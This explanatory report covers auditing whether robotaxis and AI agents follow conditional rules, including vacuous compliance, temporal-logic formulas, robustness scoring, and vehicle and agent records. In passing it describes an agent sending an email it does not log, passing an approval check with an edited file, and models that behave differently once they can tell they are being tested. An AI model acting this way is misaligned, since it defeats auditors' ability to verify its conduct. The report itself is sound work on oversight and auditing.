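# Auditing whether autonomous systems follow conditional behavioral rules

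## What would show that a machine obeyed an "if this, then that" rule?

Many rules for self-driving vehicles and AI agents are conditional, meaning they require or forbid an action only in a stated situation. A car must stop for a school bus if the bus has stopped with its red lights flashing. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act through software tools, may have to get a person's approval before it emails anyone outside the firm. The company or body that runs the system, called the operator, usually holds most of the records. An auditor is anyone outside the operator who uses those records to check whether the system followed the rule.

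### The parts of a conditional rule

A conditional rule has up to four parts. The trigger is the situation that makes the rule apply, and the response is what the rule then requires or forbids. Exceptions are listed circumstances in which the rule doesn't apply. A time limit sets when the response is due or how long it must last.

The school-bus rule in the Texas *Transportation Code* has a trigger, a required action, an end point and exceptions. It applies when a driver on a highway approaches, from either direction, a school bus that has stopped there to pick up or drop off a student and is operating its visual signal. The driver must stop before reaching the bus and wait until the bus moves off, its driver signals the car to proceed, or the visual signal is turned off. The statute sets no limit in seconds. A driver need not stop for a bus on a separate roadway, or for one in certain loading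 zones on controlled-access highways where pedestrians may not cross. A left-turn lane alone does not make two roadways separate, so even with perfect video of the car and the bus, an auditor also needs to know what lay between them.

Checking that a vehicle stopped is different from checking that it stayed stopped. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the robotaxi company Waymo described vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then proceeded before the bus's signals ended. An audit that checked only whether a vehicle stopped would have passed some of them.

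Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, states the email rule with similar precision, as policy P-7 of an imaginary firm. Each email that takes an attachment outside the firm must be covered by a grant, a permission from a separate authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. The auditor starts from a sent email and looks for an earlier approval, whereas in the bus example the auditor starts from the flashing lights and checks what the car did next.

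### Which cases test the rule

The trigger is present or absent, and the system makes the response or does not. That gives four cases.

| | Response made | Response not made |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | Car stops for a flashing bus; external email has prior approval. The system obeyed. | Car drives past a flashing bus; external email has no approval. The system broke the rule. |
| Trigger absent | Car stops for a bus with its lights off; internal email has approval anyway. | Car drives past a bus with its lights off; internal email has no approval. |

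Only the top row tests the rule, because the system cannot break it in any of the bottom-row cases. Those cases are therefore not evidence that the system would have obeyed.

People often look for the wrong evidence when they check an "if this, then that" rule, even though the logic is easy to accept. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys, 2013) describes the classic demonstration, the Wason selection task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, T, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has a 4 on its back. The right answer is A and 7, since only those cards could reveal an A without a 4. Typically around 10% of people choose correctly, and most choose A and 4. When the rule is a bargain that someone could cheat on, such as filling the tank after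 borrowing a car, 65–80% do.

An auditor's records resemble those cards, with one half visible and the other still to look up. The auditor can find a breach by checking every external email for approval, or by checking where every unapproved email went. A folder of approved emails is like the 4 card because it can't reveal a breach, no matter how many emails it contains. It is also probably the folder an operator would most like to send.

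### Vacuous compliance

A system complies with a rule vacuously when it avoids breaking the rule only because the trigger never occurred or was never recorded. The idea comes from logic, and people who check business logs use it routinely. In *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery*, Norouzifar and van der Aalst (2025) split each rule into an activation condition (the trigger) and a target condition (the response). They then classify each trace, the time-ordered record of one run. A trace violates the rule if only the activation condition holds, satisfies it if both conditions hold, and satisfies it vacuously if the activation condition does not hold.

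For machines with sensors, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) works through a rule with time limits:

□[0,5] (req ⇒ ◇[0,10] ack)

Under this rule, any request that occurs from time 0 to time 5 must be followed by an acknowledgement within 10 units of time. A trace with no request is useless as a test, because the rule would still hold if "ack" were replaced with any other formula. For example, a car that never meets a flashing school bus has complied with the Texas statute, but it would also have complied with a statute that ordered it to speed up when it met one.

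*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a 1997 finding from IBM that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. IBM also found that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

The remedy in log checking is to count triggers instead of traces. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes two ratios, the share of triggers (called "activations") that end in fulfilment and the share that end in violation. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips, meets a school bus with flashing lights on 12 of them and drives past it on 3. The fleet breaks the rule on 0.03% of trips but 25% of triggers, and only the 25% measures how it responds to school buses. If a log contains no triggers, both ratios are zero by convention. A violation ratio of zero can therefore mean that the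 system always obeyed the rule or that the rule was never triggered, and an auditor needs the fulfilment ratio to tell which.

Counting triggers works only if the log contains them. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, built a traffic-law monitor that runs on the vehicle and reads the vehicle's own perception and decision data. The monitor checks for violations of each article of the law only once that article's trigger is satisfied. This suits real-time use, where situations arrive in no particular order. But if such a monitor had a school-bus article and the car's cameras missed the flashing lights, the car could drive past the bus and the monitor would record no violation, because the same perception error that caused the breach would also keep the article from being triggered.

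Agent logs have the same weakness. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how many phases of a run, such as retries and approvals, a log covers. They acknowledge that this measure alone cannot distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that occurred but was not logged. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but treat the problem as open.

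### What a claim of compliance must fix first

An auditor cannot check the claim "A person approves every external email" as it stands. Zhao argues that a claim about an agent becomes checkable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the decision rule that turns findings into a verdict.

For the imaginary firm, the policy is P-7, version 3. The actions are emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses between 1 and 31 March 2026. The records are the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway through which every external email must pass. The gateway's log is independent, meaning that neither the agent nor the team running the agent controls it. The decision rule specifies what the auditor will conclude if, for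 example, a grant is missing.

Zhao's rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's original sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows one approval to cover a batch of documents sent to the same recipient. Anyone who later reads that the claim passed should also check what it covers.

A robotaxi operator would have to specify the same four things. The rule might be the Texas statute as it stood on a given date, and the scope might be every encounter with a stopped school bus in one city during one school term. The records might be the vehicles' sensor logs and video from cameras on the buses. The decision rule would have to cover cases such as footage too blurred to show whether the bus's lights were on.

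Both sides should agree on all this before anyone opens a record. Zhao borrows the requirement from assurance engagements, in which an accountant first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable, then checks an organisation's statement against those criteria. Early agreement also matters because if the scope is still open when a breach turns up, the operator can redraw it to exclude the breach. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging but, as Zhao points out, does not specify which records settle which claim, so the two sides still have to agree on that themselves.

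### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

An audit finds such a claim supported if the evidence establishes it, contradicted if the evidence refutes it, and undecidable if the evidence cannot settle it.

A claim of compliance usually covers every action in scope, which makes it easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated breach within the scope contradicts the claim, even if half the other records are missing. Supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conformed. Suppose an agent's log lists two external emails, both with approval. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and not logged it. An auditor who has only that log therefore cannot return "supported", however many compliant entries it contains.

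Proving that a system broke a rule sometimes requires complete records. One good video can establish that a vehicle drove past a bus with its lights flashing. But proving that a system sent an email without approval also means showing that no approval was given, and a missing entry in the approval log shows that only if the log is complete for the period.

Showing that a machine obeyed its rule in every case is hard but not hopeless for email, because a firm can force all outgoing mail through one gateway and compare the gateway's log with the agent's. Every encounter a vehicle has is much harder to identify because streets have no such gateway, so auditors may only be able to support a claim about a defined set of encounters.

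Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a particular field and none of the relevant log entries contains it, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log holds. For example, an auditor cannot tell which emails went outside the firm from a log that omits recipients. Zhao wants auditors to name the missing record whenever they return an undecidable verdict, and to report a lost log as a failing separate from any breach of the rule.

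Under this definition, a claim of compliance can be vacuous, meaning it is supported only because the rule was never triggered. If complete records show that the agent sent no external emails in March, the claim that every external email that month had approval is true and supported, but it is not evidence that the agent follows the rule. A verdict of "supported" should therefore include the number of times the rule was triggered.

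### Records from the field and tests before release

An auditor can test a system before release or examine what it did in service. Nian and colleagues write that an inspector can read code and settings before deployment but cannot observe what the system will do in service. They add that an investigator can later gather evidence from several systems, but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

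Testing has a large advantage for conditional rules because the tester can create the trigger. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a Chinese competition in which 20 automated driving systems, the hardware and software that drive without a human's continuous control, faced 15 urban scenarios. The organisers used background vehicles that moved on cue to provoke violations. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. It would take far longer to observe enough encounters with ambulances in ordinary traffic to test all 20 systems.

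Creating the trigger takes skill when the system is a conversational agent. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pose as a customer of a simulated flight-booking agent that had 20 policies to follow. Over 50 conversations, random scenarios exposed breaches of one policy, a larger model without this training exposed breaches of seven, and the best trained auditors exposed breaches of twelve. Many breaches appear only after several harmless-looking turns. For example, a rule about confirming before payment is not triggered until the customer is ready to pay. Because the score counts only breaches, it does not show whether the agent obeyed the eight policies that the best auditors never caught it breaking or whether the conversations never triggered them.

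Tests also do not establish how far their results apply in service. In a consensus statement on AI safety research from a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for benchmarks that narrow the gap between reliability under evaluation and in the real world, and for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Field records avoid both problems, but auditors must wait for the triggering condition to occur and can use only what the recorders captured. Field records can also show that a repair did not fully work. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA is reviewing Waymo's school-bus fix because violations continued, most of them after the company said it had updated every affected vehicle.

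### Who does the checking

Safety regulators look for defects across a fleet. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's first inquiry, cites media reports as the reason for it. The agency then asked the company for information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which treats the issue as the system's ability to follow school-bus laws. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) describes a federal investigation involving another conditional rule, the speed limit near schools.

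Accident investigators look for causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), for example, is examining a January 2026 incident in Austin and similar ones to determine the probable cause, and intends to recommend ways to prevent more. Courts decide individual offences and penalties. In Texas, illegally passing a school bus normally carries a fine of $500 to $1,250 for a first offence, and the court may suspend the driver's licence after a repeat conviction. When software is driving, it is not obvious whose licence the court could suspend.

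Customers' only leverage is their contract. Zhao advises buyers of AI agents to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or an auditor it appoints can obtain it. Independent evaluators often have less leverage. The auditor that Mishra and colleagues trained saw only what a customer would see, not the agent's tool calls, but the software that scored its findings needed the full trace. Bengio and colleagues list secure access for independent third parties as a priority for evaluation research.

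## How is a written rule turned into a test that a log can pass or fail?

A program can check a log against a rule only after someone has expressed the rule in terms the program can compute. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides this work into codification, which turns the sentence into a logical formula, and concretisation, which defines what each term in the formula means on the road, often by choosing a number.

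### The statute's words

Under Texas's school-bus rule, Section 545.066, a driver "shall stop before reaching the school bus" and then "may not proceed until" one of three events occurs. The person encoding this rule has to make a decision about almost every phrase.

| Words of the statute | Symbol | What the encoder has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "approaching from either direction" | near | How far from the bus "approaching" begins |
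| "to receive or discharge a student" | bus | Whether any stopped school bus counts, or only one with students getting on or off |
| "operating a visual signal" | lit | What counts as operating, since the lamps flash |
| Exceptions for separate roadways and some loading zones | exempt | Which map or image shows what lies between the roadways |
| "shall stop" | halted | What speed reading counts as zero |
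| "before reaching the school bus" | reached | Which end of the bus to measure to |

Other parts of the code settle some of this. The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 541.401* defines a required stop as "to completely cease movement", so slowing to walking pace is not enough. Section 547.701, in FindLaw's copy, requires four alternately flashing red lights on a school bus but makes stop arms optional. A test that required an extended stop arm would miss any bus without one, and a test that required a glowing lamp in every video frame might record the signal as off between flashes. The lights must be visible from 500 feet (about 150 metres) in normal sunlight, so that distance is one defensible threshold for "approaching".

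The trigger also depends on the bus driver switching on the warning lights, which Texas law requires when the bus stops for students. If the bus driver forgets, "lit" is false and the approaching car has no duty to stop under this section.

### From sentence to formula

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra operators for time. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives examples that are close to plain English, such as "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left". The school-bus rule needs three operators:

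- "Always", written □, means that whatever follows it holds at every moment.
- "Implies", written ⇒, makes a statement that is false only when the left side holds and the right side does not. "a ⇒ b" is the same as "not a, or b", which is why a rule counts as kept when its trigger never occurs.
- "Until", written U, joins two conditions. "p U q" means that q happens at some moment and p holds at every moment before that.

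The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". Let "trigger" stand for near ∧ bus ∧ lit ∧ ¬exempt. The exceptions go inside the trigger, which is also where *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts them. Let "onset" be the first moment of an encounter at which the trigger holds, and let "over" mean that the bus has moved off, its driver has signalled the car on, or the visual signal has gone off. The statute's two duties then become two formulas:

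Stop: □(onset ⇒ (¬reached U (halted ∨ over)))

Hold: □((trigger ∧ halted) ⇒ (halted U over))

Under the first formula, a car that meets a flashing bus must not reach it before either halting or being released. Under the second, a car that has halted for the bus must stay halted until its release.

A car can satisfy either duty while violating the other. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped and then drove past the flashing lights, which satisfies Stop but violates Hold. A car that drives past without slowing violates Stop but satisfies Hold vacuously, because it never stopped, so an auditor who tested only Hold would pass it.

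Small changes to the formulas change which cars fail. With "trigger" in place of "onset", the duty to stop would restart every second, so the car that stopped and drove on would also fail Stop, and the auditor could no longer tell the two breaches apart. Under Hold as written, any movement is a breach, even if the car only rolls forward two metres and stops again. Replacing "halted U over" with "¬reached U over" would let the car creep closer but not pass. The word "proceed" could be read either way, so the auditor and the operator need to choose a reading before they open the log.

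### Running the formulas on a log

Here is an invented log of one encounter. No exception applies, the bus does not move, and its driver does not wave the car on. A negative distance means the car has passed the point where it reaches the bus.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
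| Distance to bus (m) | 26 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 | −6 | −14 |
| Signal | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |

The encounter begins at second 0. The car halts at second 4, 10 metres short of the bus, so Stop passes. It must then stay halted until the signal turns off at second 10, but it is moving again by second 6 and reaches the bus between seconds 8 and 9, so Hold fails.

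### By how much the car broke the rule

A plain pass or fail treats a car that crept forward the same as one that accelerated past the children. It also doesn't allow for what *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding a speed limit to avoid an obstacle. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, adds a number called robustness. *FixDrive* (2025), which checks simulated cars against Chinese and Singaporean traffic law, uses the formula □(speed < 60) as an example. Its robustness is 60 minus the highest speed in the log, so a car that peaked at 57 scores +3 and one that peaked at 72 scores −12. A positive score means that the log satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it (*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, 2019).

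The score of a longer formula comes from the scores of its parts. In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), "not" flips the sign, "and" and "always" take the lowest score, and "or" takes the highest. For "p U q" ("p until q"), the program looks at each moment when q could be met and finds the lowest score among q at that moment and p before it. The highest of these results is the formula's score.

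To score the invented log, suppose that "halted" means a speed of at most 0.1 m/s, since sensors rarely read exactly zero. The score for "halted" at any second is 0.1 minus the speed. Yes-or-no terms, such as the signal, score plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false. Stop then scores +0.1. This is the highest score any car could get by halting, because speed cannot fall below zero, so the small number does not indicate a narrow pass.

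By the standard calculation, the car broke Hold by only 0.1 m/s, even though it passed a flashing school bus at 8 m/s (29 km/h). Hold uses "a implies b", which means "not a, or b", so its score is the higher of the scores for "not a" and "b". At second 4 the car satisfies "halted" by 0.1, so "not halted" scores −0.1. The other part scores −7.9, because the car reached 8 m/s while the signal was still on. The higher of the two, −0.1, becomes the score for Hold.

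The arithmetic is right, but the result doesn't measure how badly the car behaved. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the robustness degree as how much a signal can change before the verdict flips. Here the smallest change that flips the verdict is to the trigger. If the car had been rolling very slightly at seconds 4 and 5 instead of standing still, the rule would not have required it to stay halted. To measure how badly a system behaved under a conditional rule, an auditor should treat the trigger as yes-or-no and score only the response, which gives −7.9.

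The repaired score can still mislead when the trigger is yes-or-no. A log with no school buses scores plus infinity, so auditors need to report the number of triggers with this score too.

### When the log ends too soon

Suppose the recording ends after second 5. The car is standing still and the lights are flashing. Stop has already passed for this encounter, and nothing that happens later can change that. Hold could still pass or fail.

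Three-valued checking handles this by adding "unknown" to pass and fail. The checker returns "pass" if every possible continuation of the log would satisfy the formula, "fail" if every continuation would violate it, and "unknown" otherwise. For Hold, the checker returns "unknown" on the invented log up to second 5 and "fail" from second 6 on, because nothing the car does later can undo the early departure. If the car had waited, the result for this encounter would have changed to "pass" when the signal went off.

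A checker that can return only pass or fail has no correct verdict for a log that ends while the car is still waiting. "Until", as defined above, requires the release to happen, so the checker fails the car even though it has done nothing wrong. A weaker version of "until" drops that requirement, so the checker passes the car even if it drove off one second after the recording ended. An auditor reading somebody else's results should therefore ask which version the software used. In the terms used for claims of compliance, such an encounter is undecidable, and the missing record is the rest of the recording.

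*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in simulation. If a simulated car enters the area that a sign governs and then crashes or gets stuck halfway through a turn, nobody can determine whether it would have obeyed the sign. The main score therefore counts only runs in which the car both obeyed the sign and reached its destination. This avoids rewarding a car for stalling, but a low score can result from breaking rules, failing to arrive, or both.

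### Traffic laws already translated

The most careful translations come from a group at the Technical University of Munich. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) encodes German motorway rules, including those on safe distance, abrupt braking, speed, overtaking on the right and keeping a lane clear for emergency vehicles. The group extracted the rules from traffic law, court decisions and legal advice, rewrote each one as a precise sentence in ordinary language, defined the terms, and then wrote the formula in temporal logic. The plain-language sentence matters for audits because a lawyer can check it without being able to read the logic.

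They then ran the formulas over recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long. Most of the recordings came from highD, a set of vehicle paths filmed by drone above German motorways. Of the vehicles, 62.92% always kept a safe distance, 77.92% kept within the speed limits, and 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. All of them passed the emergency-lane rule, but only because it applies solely in congestion or slow-moving traffic, which the recordings did not contain. Maierhofer and colleagues took a better approach to the rule about vehicles joining from an access ramp, which they left out of the highD results because the filmed stretches had no ramps.

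Two years later, the group's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) translated the stop sign into a requirement that any vehicle passing the stop line must, at some earlier time, have stood still within a metre of it for three seconds. They counted 0.1 m/s or less as standing still. At two filmed junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied. Most of the others rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it.

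That 90% is a share of all recorded vehicles, not of triggers. Most of those vehicles never passed a stop sign, so the figure overstates compliance. The junction study also simulated traffic lights with randomly behaving vehicles, and about 18% of them broke the red- and yellow-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. A robustness score would distinguish these late stops from a car crossing at full speed.

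These were mostly ordinary drivers, so the results are weak evidence about machines. Smirnova and colleagues tested 17 planners, the software that chooses a car's path, on rules for 34 traffic signs. They built each scene so that obeying required a decision. For instance, when a sign forbade using a road, that road was the shortest way to the destination. Standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9–9.0% of cases. Retraining one of them on examples of lawful driving raised its score from 5.9% to 72.3%. However, the benchmark leaves out the signs most like the rules in an agent's policy, which are those whose meaning depends on a further condition, such as restrictions for certain hours or vehicles.

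Translating laws by hand is slow, and the laws keep changing. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, the source of the Chinese competition described earlier, uses a small language model instead. Its developers split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the road situations in which it applies, using a list of 227 labels. Given a new scene, the system retrieves every provision whose labels all match, and the model turns these provisions into things the car must or must not do. When assigning labels to provisions, the system found 95% of the correct labels, but about 24% of the labels it assigned were wrong.

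A provision applies only when all its labels match, so one wrongly tagged "crosswalk" would never apply at a junction without a crosswalk, and every car there would count as compliant whatever it did. On a measure of word overlap with an expert's version, the derived duties scored 0.73 for required behaviour and 0.77 for forbidden behaviour, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 for the same model without the labels. Word overlap is a weak test of legal meaning, because deleting "not" from "may not proceed" reverses the rule but leaves most of the words in place. The approach looks useful for drafting tests if a lawyer checks each sentence, as in Munich.

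### Vague words become numbers

Some rules contain terms that no statute defines. The British Highway Code tells drivers at a junction to wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) abbreviates the phrase to the symbol SG. The symbol is enough for reasoning about the order of a driver's actions, but a log records measurements in metres and seconds, so an auditor needs a formula that defines a safe gap in those units.

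The motorway study supplies one for "safe distance". The gap must be long enough for the following car to avoid a crash if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

safe distance = v² / 2a − v₁² / 2a₁ + v·t

Here v and a are the speed and maximum braking of the following car, v₁ and a₁ are those of the car ahead, and t is the follower's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², a₁ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45.0 − 42.9 + 9.0, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be about 32 metres. A car following at 20 metres therefore passes the test with the 0.3-second reaction time and fails it with the one-second reaction time, although both versions translate the same law faithfully.

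A grace period can also make the test fairer. If another vehicle cuts in and shrinks the gap, the study's formula gives the driver three seconds to restore it. The researchers list this value, which the German law does not specify, among their own parameters, along with the reaction time. An auditor should expect a similar list from anyone who reports a compliance rate.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) measured how changing a rule's formal definition affects the results. They formalised 19 driving rules, ranked them, and used the ranking to predict which of two paths people would prefer in a set of 92 traffic scenes. Their rule about staying on the correct side of the road originally applied to the whole car. When they applied it only to the car's centre point, the predicted preference changed in 69 comparisons, and the rule that decided the comparison changed in 171.

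Both sides should also fix in advance how the severity score is calculated, because the method affects which behaviour is penalised. For keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues normally record the single worst intrusion on a trip. They also tried adding up all intrusions, which penalises a car that constantly drives a little too close.

### When two rules collide

A car might be stopped for a flashing school bus when an ambulance approaches from behind with its siren on. Section 545.156 of the same Texas code requires the driver to move immediately to the right-hand edge of the road and stop there, but Section 545.066 forbids the driver to proceed. Neither section refers to the other. Pulling over breaches the strict version of Hold, but the looser version forbids only passing the bus, so the car can obey both sections.

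A better translation removes that conflict, but some rules still conflict when translated correctly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a car that can avoid hitting an obstacle only by crossing a double line. A rulebook resolves such conflicts by ranking rules in order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For example, a speed limit of 45 km/h could score the time spent above 45, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", the car crosses the line to avoid the obstacle.

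Censi and colleagues don't require every rule to be ranked against every other. When rules are left unranked, there are some pairs of outcomes where neither ranks above the other, and the designer may choose between them. An auditor can't fault a choice that the rulebook left open.

Chang and colleagues turn a rulebook into a single error value. Each broken rule adds 2ⁿ to the error, where n is the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others together. Their ranking agreed with human preferences about 81% of the time, nearly as often as the median annotator agreed with the majority (about 84%).

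The important question for an audit is who ranks the rules. Censi and colleagues, who worked for the self-driving company nuTonomy, wrote that priorities should ideally come from nationwide regulation based on public discussion. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that they did not explain how to select a rulebook for a given situation. Chang and colleagues expect the ranking to vary; for example, an ambulance on duty might put progress above road rules. The operator should therefore file its rulebook before any incident. If the system breaks a lower-ranked rule to follow a higher-ranked one, the auditor should still count a breach and record the higher-ranked rule as the reason.

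### An ordering rule for an agent

Zhao's email policy, P-7, is easier to translate because it only requires checking earlier events. In temporal logic it would be □(send ⇒ ◆approve), where ◆ means "at some earlier moment". The checker can decide whether the policy was followed as soon as the email is sent, without waiting for a later event as it must with the bus.

The short formula is too weak, however. One approval in January would satisfy it for every email sent afterwards. The check has to match each email with a grant that covers it, which a few lines of code can do:

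```python
def check_p7(email, grants):
    if None in (email.recipient, email.files, email.sent_at):
        return "undecidable"
    if not is_external(email.recipient) or not email.files:
        return "not triggered"
    for g in grants:
        if (g.recipient == email.recipient
                and set(email.files) <= set(g.files)
                and g.approved_by_person
                and g.approved_at < email.sent_at):
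            return "kept"
    return "broken"
```

The function reports "not triggered" separately, so cases where the rule never applied don't count as passes. Its results are reliable only if the list of grants is complete and the clocks on the authorization server and the mail gateway agree. If the authorization server's clock is three seconds ahead, an approval given two seconds before an email leaves will seem to have come afterwards. "files" should hold fingerprints calculated from the files' contents, because with file names alone, the agent could send a document that someone had edited after the approval and still pass.

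### A privacy policy as a checkable model

Unlike P-7, which came with precise terms, most policies that agents are supposed to follow are pages of prose. In *AUDAGENT*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built a tool that reads a privacy policy and then monitors an agent's data in real time. For each type of data, the tool fills five slots: what the company collects, under what conditions, for what purposes, to whom it discloses the data, and how long it keeps them. In their example from OpenAI's policy, the company collects location information, such as an IP address, when someone uses its services. It processes this information to give more accurate answers and may pass it to hosting providers and customer-support vendors. For retention, they cite a 30-day limit on chats.

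Several language models fill in the slots independently. The tool checks which answers mean the same thing and keeps the majority version. While the agent runs, a program on the user's device scans the agent's inputs and outputs for sensitive data, using Microsoft's Presidio detector. A graph of terms links specific items to broader ones, so the tool can recognise an IP address as location information. Small state machines built from the policy then follow each piece of data and flag any step the policy does not permit.

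Using AudAgent, Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies contain no explicit safeguard for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers, and that many agents, including some that run on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process such data through outside tools. An agent can therefore comply with its policy while doing something most users would object to. AudAgent blocks these operations even if the policy permits them, which protects the user but doesn't check compliance with the policy.

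Some of the five slots are harder to check than others. A monitor on the user's device can detect that an address went to an outside service, but not what the service used it for, or whether a company deleted a chat from its own servers after 30 days. Majority voting also gives the wrong result when most of the models misread an ambiguous clause in the same way.

### Rules that resist translation

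Some rules can't be turned into a formula over the log. Suppose a hospital tells its agent not to disclose anything that identifies staff or patients, and the agent writes to a supplier that the surgeon who won last spring's city marathon is on sick leave. The message would pass a check for names, numbers and addresses, but anyone could find the surgeon's name in the race results.

It is harder still when the information is split across several emails. One might mention a patient's age, another the ward, and a third the date of an accident. No single email identifies the patient, but a recipient of all three may be able to do so with the help of a local newspaper.

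"Safe distance" was also vague, but once two parties agree on the braking and reaction times, the log contains everything else they need. Agreeing on a definition is not enough to test whether a message identifies someone, because that depends on what the recipient already knows or can find out, which the agent's log does not contain.

The hospital could adopt a narrower rule, such as a ban on sending names, dates of birth and record numbers. A program can check that rule, but a verdict of "supported" would then cover only the listed items, and the marathon email would pass. The auditor could instead have a person or a language model judge each message, but the judge's error rate would limit how reliable the verdict is.

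## What do self-driving vehicles record, and which rules can be checked from it?

To check the school-bus rule, an auditor needs a self-driving car's speed, its distance from the bus and the state of the bus's lights throughout the encounter. The car estimates all of these as it drives, but most of the data is lost unless the car or its operator saves it. An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of data around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs what the automated driving system (ADS) did, such as switching on or falling back to a safe stop. Fleet logs hold whatever else the operator chose to keep.

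### Three records from one car

| | EDR | DSSAD | Fleet logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a recording | A crash, usually a sudden change of speed or an airbag firing | Any event on a fixed list; a collision or similar event also starts a detailed recording | Whatever the operator chooses |
| How long it covers | Typically 5 seconds before the crash and a fraction of a second after | A single moment for each listed event; camera images run from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after | Anything from a short clip to the whole trip |
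| Rate | Speed twice a second in older designs, ten times in newer rules and proposals | One entry per listed event; repeated readings around a triggering event | Set by the operator |
| Who can read it | Anyone with the retrieval tool and a legal right to the data | Authorised parties, through a standard interface | The operator, and anyone it agrees or has to show |

The EDR is the oldest of these. The US rules for it (49 CFR Part 563) apply to light vehicles whose makers choose to fit one. A recording starts when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag deploys. For the 5 seconds before the crash, the recorder keeps the car's speed and whether the brake was on. In December 2024 NHTSA amended the rules to lengthen this period to 20 seconds, at ten readings a second, in future vehicles.

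Some crashes leave no EDR record. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of technical advice to the British government, point out that EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger a recording. An EDR record also need not include when or where the crash happened. A proposed amendment to the UN's EDR rules, summarised in *UN R160* (2026) on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, puts the date, time, location and vehicle identification number outside the regulation's scope. This protects drivers' privacy, but an auditor may be unable to match an EDR record to footage from a street camera.

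Part 563 requires carmakers to make a retrieval tool commercially available, so reading an EDR is not technically difficult, but getting permission is harder. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Most other people need consent, a court order or another legal ground to access the data, although federal safety investigators have their own right of access. A robotaxi's owner is often its operator, so a law written to protect motorists can give the audited company control over the record.

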